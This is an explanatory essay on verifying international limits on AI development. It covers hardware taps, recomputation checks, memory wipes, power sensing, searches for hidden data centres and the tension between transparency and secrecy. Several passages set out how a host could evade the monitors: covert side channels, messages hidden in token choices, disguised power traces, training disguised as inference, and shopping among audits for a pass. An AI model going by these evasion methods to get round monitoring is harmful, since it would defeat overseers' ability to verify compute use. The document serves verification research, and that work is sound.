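The manufacturer of the gateway's processors could sabotage them. Cankaya's system overview cites research showing that a manufacturer can do this by changing the chemical treatment of a chip's silicon. The change leaves the chip's layout the same and is very hard to detect, even with an electron microscope.

The gateway therefore includes no processor that both sides have to trust, and relies on optical splitters for its security. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses glass fibres together so that light entering one leaves through two, and either side can inspect the join with a microscope. The inspector's processor calculates the hashes, and a splitter gives the host an identical copy of everything that processor sends. The host calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and checks that the processor has sent nothing else.

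The inspector's processor could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light. To prevent this, the host's equipment converts the signal to electricity and sends it out again as new light, at slightly randomised times. The inspector may then suspect the host of altering the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the inspector's device.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They acknowledge that the gateway cannot stop someone from smuggling information through prompts, because customers can write anything they like in them. They also acknowledge that it can block the results of a secret computation but not the computation itself.

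Information could also leave without using the cables, for instance by radio. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that shielding, jamming, sensors and inspections could limit such leaks to a few kilobits per second, for less than 1 per cent of the cost of the computers. At 5 kilobits per second, smuggling out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. The estimate comes from a three-week literature survey, not a test.

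The same rate would be far too high for the auditing room, where the inspector's machines handle the host's secrets. A few thousand characters describing a new training method would take only seconds to send. The room is much smaller than a data centre, though, so the parties can guard it more strictly.

### Why honest reruns can differ

Recomputation works only if an honest rerun gives nearly the same answer, but AI models often give different answers to the same input. Some of this variation is deliberate and comes from the random sampling that chatbots use. The host can make the sampling repeatable by recording the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices.

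The rest of the variation comes from rounding, which depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers. That order may vary with the type of chip or how many requests it is handling at once. A tiny difference can change one token, which then affects all the text after it.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares each recorded token with what a trusted copy of the model predicts from the same preceding text and seed. It does not require a perfect match.

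Suppose the model gives "yes" a 60 per cent chance and "no" a 40 per cent chance, and the software picks "yes" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.6. Rounding on another machine might move the boundary to 0.6001. If the random number is 0.31, both machines pick "yes," so a host that recorded "no" would have to explain why. Rounding alone would cause a mismatch only if the number fell between 0.6 and 0.6001. Such a mismatch does not affect the rest of the check, because the trusted copy continues from the recorded text instead of its own.

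If an inspector tolerates any mismatches, a cheating host could hide a message in its answers by deliberately choosing the other token in borderline cases. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that the rounding only looks random, and that software simulating the chip can reproduce it exactly. An inspector could then insist on identical results.

### Amodo's tests of taps and memory wipes

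Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The firm has tested some of the parts but has not reported results for the whole system.

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* examines whether a tap can hash traffic as fast as it arrives. The test link carried up to 400 gigabits per second, a common speed in AI data centres, though some links are already two to four times faster. A server with a 32-core processor kept up when the traffic came in packets of 1,500 bytes or more. With 64-byte packets, a full link would deliver about 595 million packets per second. Amodo's equipment could not generate packets that fast, and the server could not keep up even at the lower rate it received.

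This failure matters because an overloaded tap misses packets, and the host has some control over packet size. Putting a server on every cable would also take up a lot of space. Amodo tried a specialised network processor, Nvidia's BlueField-3, but it reached only about 162 gigabits per second.

There may also be a security problem. The fastest methods, SipHash and AES-GMAC, use a secret key and protect only against people who do not have it. In Cankaya's design, the host must recalculate the hashes to check the tap, so it seems to need the key. A host with the key might be able to invent different traffic that produces the same hash. BLAKE3, a standard cryptographic hash that needs no key, kept up only with packets of 9,000 bytes. AI data centres use packets of that size for large transfers, but they also carry smaller ones.

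Amodo has also worked on wiping memory. A host that secretly trains a model inside the monitored group has to store the changing weights somewhere, and regular wipes would destroy them. To prove a wipe, the host fills its memory with numbers that leave no room for anything else. The inspector then asks for the contents of random locations and allows too little time for the host to fetch them from elsewhere or recalculate them.

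Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* calculates that sending enough random numbers to fill a rack, about 500 terabytes, would take two to three hours over a typical link. Amodo instead sends a short seed, from which the host generates the numbers by repeated hashing. A host could cheat by leaving out some of the numbers and recalculating them on demand. Amodo's processor can calculate 40.9 million hashes per second, or 40,900 in the one millisecond that Amodo assumes for a reply. The test therefore uses only numbers that take at least 65,536 hashes to recalculate.

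Finding such numbers takes a lot of extra work because each depends on a long series of earlier results. Filling 130 gibibytes of memory by the simplest approach would take about 61 hours. Amodo made this much faster by dividing the memory into sections and filling them in parallel. It also had to correct the first version of its results, which left out part of the security requirement.

Amodo wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, along with an attached drive. It also ran speed tests on larger hardware. Some later discussion has described this work as a test in which wiping a rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, but Amodo measured neither figure.

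The 24-hour figure comes from a test of a single one-terabyte drive, which slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and took about 95 minutes to fill. At that rate, the 15 terabytes of storage in one of Nvidia's newer GB200 systems would take about a day to fill. Amodo estimates, also by scaling up from smaller tests, that wiping only the working memory of a GB200 tray, one of the units that make up a rack, would take 43 minutes.

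The 100 terabytes appear to be an outside reader's calculation. Solid-state drives hold some storage in reserve that a computer cannot normally use, but a host might reach it by rewriting the drive's internal software. Across a whole rack, this reserve could be large. Amodo itself concludes that less than one gibibyte should escape a wipe if engineers strip the operating system down to a minimum. That figure presumably excludes the reserve.

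Both difficulties come from the drives, so moving the drives out of the racks might largely solve them. Amodo plans to study what a data centre built that way would look like.

### Power sensors and Lucid's red team

A power sensor can be placed outside the computers, and it reveals very little about the data inside them. It can show how hard the chips are working but is much less useful for showing what they are working on.

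Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a trial of a system that combines power readings and network monitoring with secure enclaves, so it does not rely entirely on measurements from outside the chips. The startup is setting up the trial on two servers with a total of 16 Nvidia H100 chips at a government-funded research institute. The system is meant to check where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded.

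Lucid aims to estimate computation from power use to within 10 per cent. That would be a good result for a trial, but an error of that size could hide a lot of computing in a large data centre. In Gloria Z's example of 10,000 chips, a host could use a concealed tenth of its computing to complete 10²⁴ operations in less than 12 days.

A host can also disguise its power use by changing the size and order of its calculations. One experimenter trained a small network on a single chip so that the power readings traced the outline of a reclining man.

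The attacks on Lucid's system may be the most valuable part of its trial. The institute's red team, whose job is to defeat the system, will write its test plan without showing it to Lucid beforehand. Both organisations have agreed to publish the results, including failures. Lucid cites a review by Amodo that found adversarial testing of recomputation had not started. The review also rated progress on securing the auditing computers and on checking the installation of taps as "not on track."

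Lucid Computing has set aside 18 months for the work and has not yet reported results. It says that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and that its system cannot check computers it is not attached to. Its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* also offers other researchers free access to a test cabinet in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing what they find, but does not guarantee them any AI chips.

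### Finished models or training runs

An agreement could restrict monitored chips to running finished, approved models (inference), or it could allow training and check that each run stays within agreed limits. The choice affects how much equipment inspectors need and how much a host must reveal.

Inference is easier to monitor than training. A group of a few hundred chips can run a large model without exchanging much data with other groups, so the taps only have to handle modest traffic. A large training run spreads across many groups, which constantly exchange huge tables of numbers. Inspectors would have to either tap the much faster links between groups or treat the whole cluster as one group. Amodo is still investigating whether optical splitters work well enough at those speeds.

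An inference-only rule also lets inspectors restrict the connections between groups of chips. Suppose each rack can send only 10 megabytes per second, which is probably enough for text. At that rate, sending a complete update for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours, while ordinary training may need a new update every few seconds. The inspector could enforce this limit without learning anything about the host's training methods.

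The objection is that training can look like inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, which is inference, and the developer then adjusts the model's weights to favour the attempts that worked. A host could run the attempts on monitored chips, smuggle out the useful ones and adjust the weights on a smaller set of unmonitored chips. Developers also want to reduce communication between chips, and the methods they are working on would weaken the speed limit.

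*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that developers could probably work around limits on training because existing prototypes for checking inference are too loose to prevent it. It also describes measures stricter than current tests that could probably delay progress by at least a year if governments introduced them early enough.

| Stricter measure | Closest work so far |
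|---|---|
| Account for more than 95% of all computation | Lucid's target for its power estimates is an error of at most 10% |
| Wipe memory every few minutes | Amodo estimates 43 minutes for a GB200 tray, without its drives |
| Recompute outputs so exactly that less than 0.01% of their capacity could carry hidden data | *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reproduces rounding exactly in simulation |

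The last measure looks the most promising, because it depends mainly on software and because exact arithmetic leaves a host little room to vary its answers. But an inspector would still have to stop customers' prompts from carrying new weights or instructions into the data centre.

Verifying training directly would avoid the need to distinguish training from inference. It would also suit an agreement that lets companies keep improving their models more slowly, which an inference-only rule does not allow. But the auditing room would have to handle training data and methods, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove that need.

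Cankaya doubts that it would be enough to check only totals, such as the amount of computation in a training run or the share of chips doing training. Those totals would not show whether a developer had used an approved model for a banned purpose or trained one in a banned way. The system overview therefore calls for evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model.

Inference-only checks seem the better choice for a temporary halt that governments want to start soon, because most of the necessary parts already exist. For a lasting agreement, they would probably only provide time to develop checks on training.

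### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter drew more attention to the field, but it only requested that tools be developed, which falls far short of an agreement to use them.

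Amodo Design, which develops such tools and so has an interest in their use, says it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims to verify first. Some tools can verify only one claim, such as that a cluster is doing no training. But Cankaya expects that what inspectors can verify will largely determine which rules governments are willing to negotiate, so engineers and diplomats could easily end up waiting for each other.

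After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control."

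The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. None of these announcements set a limit on training or gave either country the right to inspect the other's data centres.

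## Finding sites that nobody declared

Suppose Washington and Beijing let in each other's inspectors, and every tap, enclave and proof worked. The inspectors could then confirm that the data centres they had checked were following the rules, but a violator could still be using one they had never heard of. To verify that no one was building the weapon, they would have to rule out every other place too, and most places are closed to them.

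A declaration is correct if everything in it is true and complete if it leaves nothing out. Iraq's nuclear declaration before the 1991 Gulf War was largely correct but badly incomplete. IAEA inspectors regularly found the declared material in order, but after the war they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at a research centre the agency had been visiting.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of AI rules in the same way, into declared and undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors check whether the host ran what it reported and whether that work obeyed the rules. Undeclared computing can take place on chips the inspectors know about or in hidden data centres. The technical tools described so far cover all of this except the hidden data centres.

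A host that wants to cheat will choose the route least likely to expose it, so the system is only about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false reports, 90 per cent of secret jobs on known chips and 40 per cent of hidden data centres, they have about a 40 per cent chance of catching such a host, and better proofs would not raise that figure.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focus mostly on chips already under control. Two of the eight include no means of finding hidden sites.

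### Following the input from factory to use

Inspectors can search for a hidden site by tracking what it would consume. If they know how much of a scarce input the world has produced, they can subtract what they have seen in use, in storage or destroyed. Whatever is missing may be at a site they don't know about.

The IAEA keeps accounts of this kind for nuclear material. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. Measurement error limits the method. A plant that separated 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 per cent could lose 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, without the loss showing clearly in its accounts.

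AI chips are easier to count, because they are separate objects and few companies can make them. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Only three firms make the special memory these chips need, and only one makes the most advanced machines for printing the chips. Inspectors at these companies could log each new chip. Baker and colleagues suggest then checking random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction, to confirm where they are and who owns them.

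Chips already sold are the harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million, which they take as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

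That ceiling is not very reassuring, because a million chips would fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each. The ceiling also holds only if the known owners are hiding nothing, which is doubtful if their own government is the suspect. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had traced only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for large ones.

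Estimates of chip smuggling show how imprecise the accounts are now. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power. That figure is the median, and the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of these chips are probably used for ordinary commercial work, but an inspector cannot rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 chips using accounts that are uncertain by more than a million.

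If governments brought new chip production under control, the search would become easier with time. No new chips could reach a hidden site, so inspectors would only have to find those that existed when the agreement began.

### Looking for the building

Large data centres are visible from space, mainly because of their cooling equipment. About 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts and give it all off as heat. Removing that heat usually takes an array of cooling towers or large chillers, but the building needs only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, so an array of them beside such a small building stands out.

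Smaller sites have weaker outward signs. In the table, these signs come from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the two limits are the strictest and the loosest in the proposals they reviewed. The times assume that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second continuously. Real training runs would take at least twice as long.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | What shows from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
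|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | very large cooling plant | 3 hours | 116 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large chillers | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 116 days | 317 years |

A stricter limit may be safer in theory, but it is much harder to verify. Under the loosest limit, a violator in a hurry needs a site that satellites would probably find, whereas under the strictest, a patient violator needs only a shipping container.

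The evidence for the 10-megawatt boundary is thin. It comes from one image-sorting program, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but the test did not include sites that somebody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end of that range would be hard to conceal.

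Electricity records are of limited help in finding secret data centres, because smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have counted also draw steady power day and night. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that inspectors track chips first rather than rely on detecting secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Its appendix adds that chips do about 1.6 times more work per watt each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site can do four times as much computing after three years while looking the same from above.

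Civilian researchers already search this way. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI combines land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of cooling equipment. The maps and permits are available because American authorities publish them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite pictures as an independent check on permits and company statements. In a secretive country, those pictures may be all that an outsider has.

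### People who know

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its scale mainly from defectors, starting with the microbiologist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989.

Baker and colleagues propose ways to make such disclosures easier. Employees could confidentially read some of what their employer had declared, so they would know if it was false. They would regularly meet inspectors in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. They could also report anonymously or for a reward. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies.

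This method works better when more people share the secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 300 people had a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 78 per cent. With 30 people, it would be 14 per cent. A government can also choose the 30 for their loyalty and watch them closely. As AI takes over more engineering work, a secret project will need fewer people, though somebody will still have to build and maintain the data centre.

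Intelligence agencies don't need the host country's cooperation, and Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from these agencies. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap but flood it with noise and disinformation, making human sources more important. It also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where spies will operate.

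One way to check a tip is a challenge inspection, which the Chemical Weapons Convention allows even at undeclared sites. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. One likely reason is that an accuser may have to reveal how it knows, and will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. The host can also refuse. In 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments learned a good deal from the refusal, but not how much plutonium North Korea had.

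The inspectors need an address as well. At Isfahan, the IAEA knows that an enrichment plant exists but, as Reuters reported, not exactly where.

### Uranium, chips and microbes

| | Fissile material | AI chips | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity of the input | very scarce: it takes a reactor or an enrichment plant to make it | scarce: a handful of companies control production | not scarce: microbes multiply, and many occur in nature |
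| Smallest facility that matters | a centrifuge hall | from a container to a very large data centre, depending on the limit | a laboratory room |
| Visibility from outside | high for reactors, low for centrifuges underground | high above about 10 MW, low below it | almost none |
| Most useful search method | material accounts and intelligence | chip accounts, then satellites and informants | informants |

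Inspectors can be fairly confident about fissile material because they can use several methods at once. A state that steals plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, and a state that makes its own plutonium needs uranium, specialised equipment and a plant.

Biology is the hardest case in every row of the table. A stolen vial would barely show in any inventory, and a few cells can grow into a large stock. Synthetic DNA is the nearest thing to a scarce input, but a state can make its own or take a microbe from nature. Defectors exposed the Soviet programme because it was enormous, but a small modern programme might involve too few people to produce a defector.

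Undeclared AI computing sites are currently closer to uranium facilities than to biology labs in how easy they are to find, but they are getting harder to find. As algorithms improve, a given AI capability takes less computing, so the computing limit meant to prevent it has to fall, and verifiers have to find smaller sites. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot keep any fixed level of AI capability out of reach indefinitely.

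### What a silent year is worth

Searching without finding anything never proves that a country has no hidden site, but it does make one less likely. Suppose inspectors start with a 10 per cent suspicion that a site exists. Their methods together have a 70 per cent chance of finding it in any one year, and they never raise a false alarm. A year then passes in silence, which can happen in two ways:

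- There is a site and the search missed it: 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03.
- There is no site: 0.9.

The chance that a site exists is now 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.9), or 3.2 per cent. After a second year without a detection, the 0.03 becomes 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.009, and the chance falls to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.9), or 1.0 per cent.

The second step treats each year's search as independent of the others. That is reasonable if the first search failed through bad luck, such as cloud on the day a satellite passed, but wrong if the host has found a method of concealment that defeats every sensor, because the same method will work again the next year.

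The next table compares three situations, each with a 70 per cent chance of detection in the first year. In the middle column, a fifth of possible hidden sites cannot be found by any method, and the search has an 87.5 per cent chance each year of finding each of the others. In the last column, the search is certain to find 70 per cent of sites and can never find the rest.

| Silent years | Each year independent | A fifth of sites undetectable | 30% of sites undetectable |
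|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.2% | 3.2% |

The inspectors have detected nothing in every column, so they cannot use their record to work out which column they are in. The host government may have a better idea, and if it is confident in its concealment, an average detection chance of 70 per cent will not deter it.

In the last column, adding a method that fails for different reasons would help, but adding more sensors of the same kind would not. If informants had a 30 per cent chance each year of exposing even the undetectable sites, five years without a detection would lower the suspicion to about 0.6 per cent. This is the main argument for combining chip accounts, satellites and informants even when each is weak, as long as no single trick can defeat them all.

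### Which parts of the search can be private

Privacy tools compute on data that somebody supplies, and the people running a hidden site supply none. These tools can still protect honest parties' records that inspectors have to search.

A chip register is the best candidate. Manufacturers could commit to the serial numbers they have shipped, and owners to the serial numbers they hold. A private comparison would reveal only the numbers that no owner, or two owners, had claimed. Inspectors could pick entries at random and ask to see those chips. As with the warhead ledger, a chip found without a matching entry would expose its owner. Competitors would not learn how many chips a company owned. The register would show that chips were missing, but not where they were.

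Baker and colleagues consider ownership records less sensitive than records of what the chips are doing. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this could help the other side target them. But both countries could retaliate, and a country that can't may be less willing to disclose where its data centres are.

Electricity companies could run an agreed query on their own records and report only the large, steady users that are not on the declared list. This might expose a company hiding from its government, but it would do little against a government that controls the electricity company.

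A challenge inspection can also be limited to one question, such as whether a building holds more than 1,000 AI chips. Under managed access, the host could cover everything else. An inspector might not need to enter every room, because a building without the wiring and cooling for a megawatt could not run that many chips. If the building did have them, someone would have to look inside, because it could still be something else, such as a hospital. Inspectors could not clear a biology laboratory by answering an equally simple question.

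Even a narrow question shows the host what the accuser suspects, and a long series of them would let the accuser rule out possible uses for a country's secret buildings. A yearly quota on requests, like the one Kennedy and Khrushchev negotiated over, would limit this. Interviews carry a similar risk, because the parties can agree on a short list of questions, but private meetings still give one side a chance to recruit the other's engineers.

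Spying and satellite photography cannot meet the standard of structured transparency, because they collect everything first and select later, and the host cannot limit what the other side keeps. But rival states use them with or without a treaty, so relying on them exposes little new. The host gives up more when an agreement requires it to make them work better, for example by opening its airspace. A plane sent to photograph cooling towers will also photograph the air bases along its route. To address this, the Open Skies Treaty of 1992 restricted cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres and let the host's officials fly on board. The United States left the treaty in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021.

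## Who chooses the questions, and what narrow questions miss

An inspector who may ask only whether a building holds more than 1,000 AI chips learns little else about it. This protects the host, but the inspector will miss any danger the treaty's drafters did not think of. Likewise, the restricted chemical analyser cannot report a nerve agent that is missing from its list.

### Dangers that nobody asked about

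METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, ran into this problem when it questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for a report on whether people could lose control of AI systems. A METR employee describes the experience in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to plan its argument about risk in advance, then write questions that were obviously relevant to that risk. It could ask whether any models were built to reason in a form other than readable English, and all four companies answered no. But METR couldn't make broad requests such as "describe your training process in detail," which might have suggested better questions.

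Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss the material. When a wider group saw it, they raised many points the first group had missed. A friend of the employee compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of asking for the blueprints.

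This account shows how a company's need to protect secrets can determine what an assessor is able to ask. It is only one person's account, and it does not show that open questions would have uncovered a danger.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, wants to remove the restriction almost entirely. Its Plan A is an arms control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate advanced AI. Under "total research transparency," everyone could see nearly anything one AI researcher can see, such as training code or experimental results. Anyone could also pay to run their own experiments. Model weights and customers' data would stay secret.

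Outsiders would then not have to guess which facts will matter. Researchers at rival companies, who have the expertise and the motive, could also point out violations.

The plan would put this research in special data centres and limit the total data leaving them to about one megabyte per second. Researchers and the public would bid for shares of that allowance, and a public database would keep a copy of everything sent. At that rate, smuggling out a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 12 days, and the thief would have to buy the whole allowance publicly.

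Algorithms are much smaller than models, so they would get out. The AI Futures Project has compared three arrangements, with estimates that it calls very rough:

| Arrangement | Who can look for unexpected dangers | Share of new algorithms expected to leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | anyone | about 67% |
| Researchers and auditors work inside a secure area, and redacted reports come out | the people inside | about 47% |
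| Researchers and auditors cannot leave the area or send messages | the people inside, who cannot warn anyone else | about 14% |

The estimate in the middle row is surprisingly high because researchers go home at night and remember what they have seen. If the estimates are even roughly right, letting people come and go adds more leakage than the further step of opening everything to the public.

Leaked algorithms would also make hidden sites smaller and harder to find. The AI Futures Project accepts this drawback because it considers bad regulation a bigger danger than secret projects. It also concedes that if companies had to publish every result, they might avoid safety research that could embarrass them.

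Plan A would require companies to give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. The METR employee expects governments to settle for something more limited. Full openness would also work poorly for other weapons, because publishing warhead designs or undisclosed biological hazards would help the people inspectors are trying to stop.

A compromise is to place assessors inside the host's organisation, where they can immediately follow up on strange answers. The METR employee is especially hopeful about this approach, but still thinks that anything short of total transparency will make AI systems harder to trust. In METR's first such exercise, only one staff member knew how the work was going, and had to hide it from a manager for three weeks. The assessor could ask more than a questionnaire allows, but had no colleagues to notice what they missed.

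Under a treaty, embedded assessors could inspect widely and release only a narrow verdict. Both governments would have to trust the assessors, which brings back the recursive oversight problem. The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on how an inquiry may widen. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends a series of increasingly revealing steps that reliably ends by attributing an anomaly to malice or technical error.

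But that procedure starts with an anomaly, and an unforeseen danger may not cause one. So the assessors would also need a small quota of questions they could ask without giving a reason.

The host should not control the choice of questions either. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a system in which a secure enclave runs an agreed audit on secret software and reveals only the verdict. A developer can run many audits and show only the certificates from those it passes. Suppose each audit has a 10 per cent chance of passing a dangerous model, independently of the others. After 20 different audits, the developer has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one genuine certificate. The parties can prevent this by choosing the audits in advance and recording every attempt.

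### How harmless answers add up

Each additional question gives an inspector another chance to learn something outside the compliance claim. Suppose an inspector knows only that a host has at most 102,400 AI chips, and may ask for proof that the number is above or below any chosen figure. Each answer can halve the range, so ten answers can narrow it to a range 100 chips wide. This can happen even if all ten proofs are perfectly zero-knowledge, because the leak comes from the statements the inspector chose to have proved.

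A fixed question leaks much less. If every host that obeys the treaty gives the same answer, an inspector cannot use it to tell one obedient host from another. Information is measured in bits, and the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. An inspector who is already 99 per cent sure that the answer will be "compliant" learns about 0.08 bits from it on average. A year of weekly answers would convey at most about 4 bits, less than the answers to five well-chosen questions about the number of chips.

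That calculation covers only the content of the answers. According to Daley, a series of reports on chip use could also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and the pattern of outages could show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could combine the reports with satellite pictures, power use, job advertisements and scientific papers. The host also has to consider what future AI systems might infer from data the inspector keeps.

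Some proofs reveal more than necessary. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) considers a company that wants to convince customers that a dataset has a certain property without showing them the data. Existing methods leak enough information to reconstruct the data's whole frequency profile (how many items occur once, how many occur twice and so on). The paper studies zero-knowledge versions as a remedy.

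*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) finds a similar problem in debates between AI systems, which have been proposed as a way for a judge to assess claims that are hard to check directly. Even accurate answers can gradually reveal a hidden hypothesis, and ending the exchange early can also reveal information. The paper suggests shorter exchanges, less precise answers and restricted access to transcripts, but notes that each could make the judge's decision less accurate.

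Daley argues that these leaks can set off a feedback loop. The example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any AI training run above a certain size:

1. The host fears collateral inference, so it restricts the data it provides.
2. With less data, the inspector is less sure that the host is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the inspector's country use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
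4. Meeting that standard takes more access, which makes the host more afraid.

The third step has a precedent in the debate over a nuclear test ban. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. The effect is real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about rock, construction and other signs that a cheat might leave. Supporters of a ban stressed how hard the muffling would be. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, shows that opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as a reason to reject the ban.

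Better analysis can make Daley's loop worse because it helps an inspector infer secrets as well as detect violations. In the worked example of Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal was possible when each unit of extra detection transferred 0.5 units of advantage to the inspector, but impossible when it transferred 1. If better software doubled what the inspector could infer from the same data without detecting more violations, the ratio would rise to 1 and the deal would become impossible. If it improved both equally, the ratio would stay at 0.5 and a deal would still be possible. The loop is therefore a serious risk of better technology, but not an inevitable result.

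As a remedy, Daley proposes a design requirement called filterability. An agreed monitoring channel should separate the compliance claim from all other information, and the host should be able to verify what the inspector collected, kept and disclosed. The parties would test how much information each tool leaks when someone repeats questions or combines the answers with other data.

Some early evidence suggests that this kind of testing can work. Daley cites recent work on "minimal disclosure" that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but considers it insufficient to show that a whole monitoring system could withstand a rival state. That caution seems right, because even a researcher who can test every question in a small task cannot list all the other information an intelligence agency might already have.

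*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would create a technical body that passes everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Each government could then check compliance for itself, which would make it harder for the technical body to hide a violation. But every other member would have to accept that two foreign intelligence services would also receive whatever it told the inspectors.

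### From one banned item to any other

A tool that searches privately for weapons can usually search privately for other things. Private matching, for example, works the same way whether the secret list contains virus fragments, stolen passwords or political cartoons.

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to check the photos that iPhone owners uploaded to iCloud for known images of child sexual abuse. The phone would turn each photo into a fingerprint designed to stay the same if the photo was resized, then use private matching to compare it with a hidden list. Neither the phone's owner nor Apple would learn the result of any individual comparison. Apple could unlock the matching images only after an account had about 30 of them, and a person would then review them. The threshold relied on secret sharing, the method that SecureDNA uses to split its key.

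This was a sophisticated use of structured transparency, but many privacy advocates and security researchers opposed it. They objected that the system would work just as well for any other pictures a government required Apple to add to the list, and that users could not read the list to check whether this had happened. Apple planned to use only fingerprints supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries, and promised to refuse government demands for anything else. Critics replied that a new law might force Apple to break its promise. Apple paused the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022.

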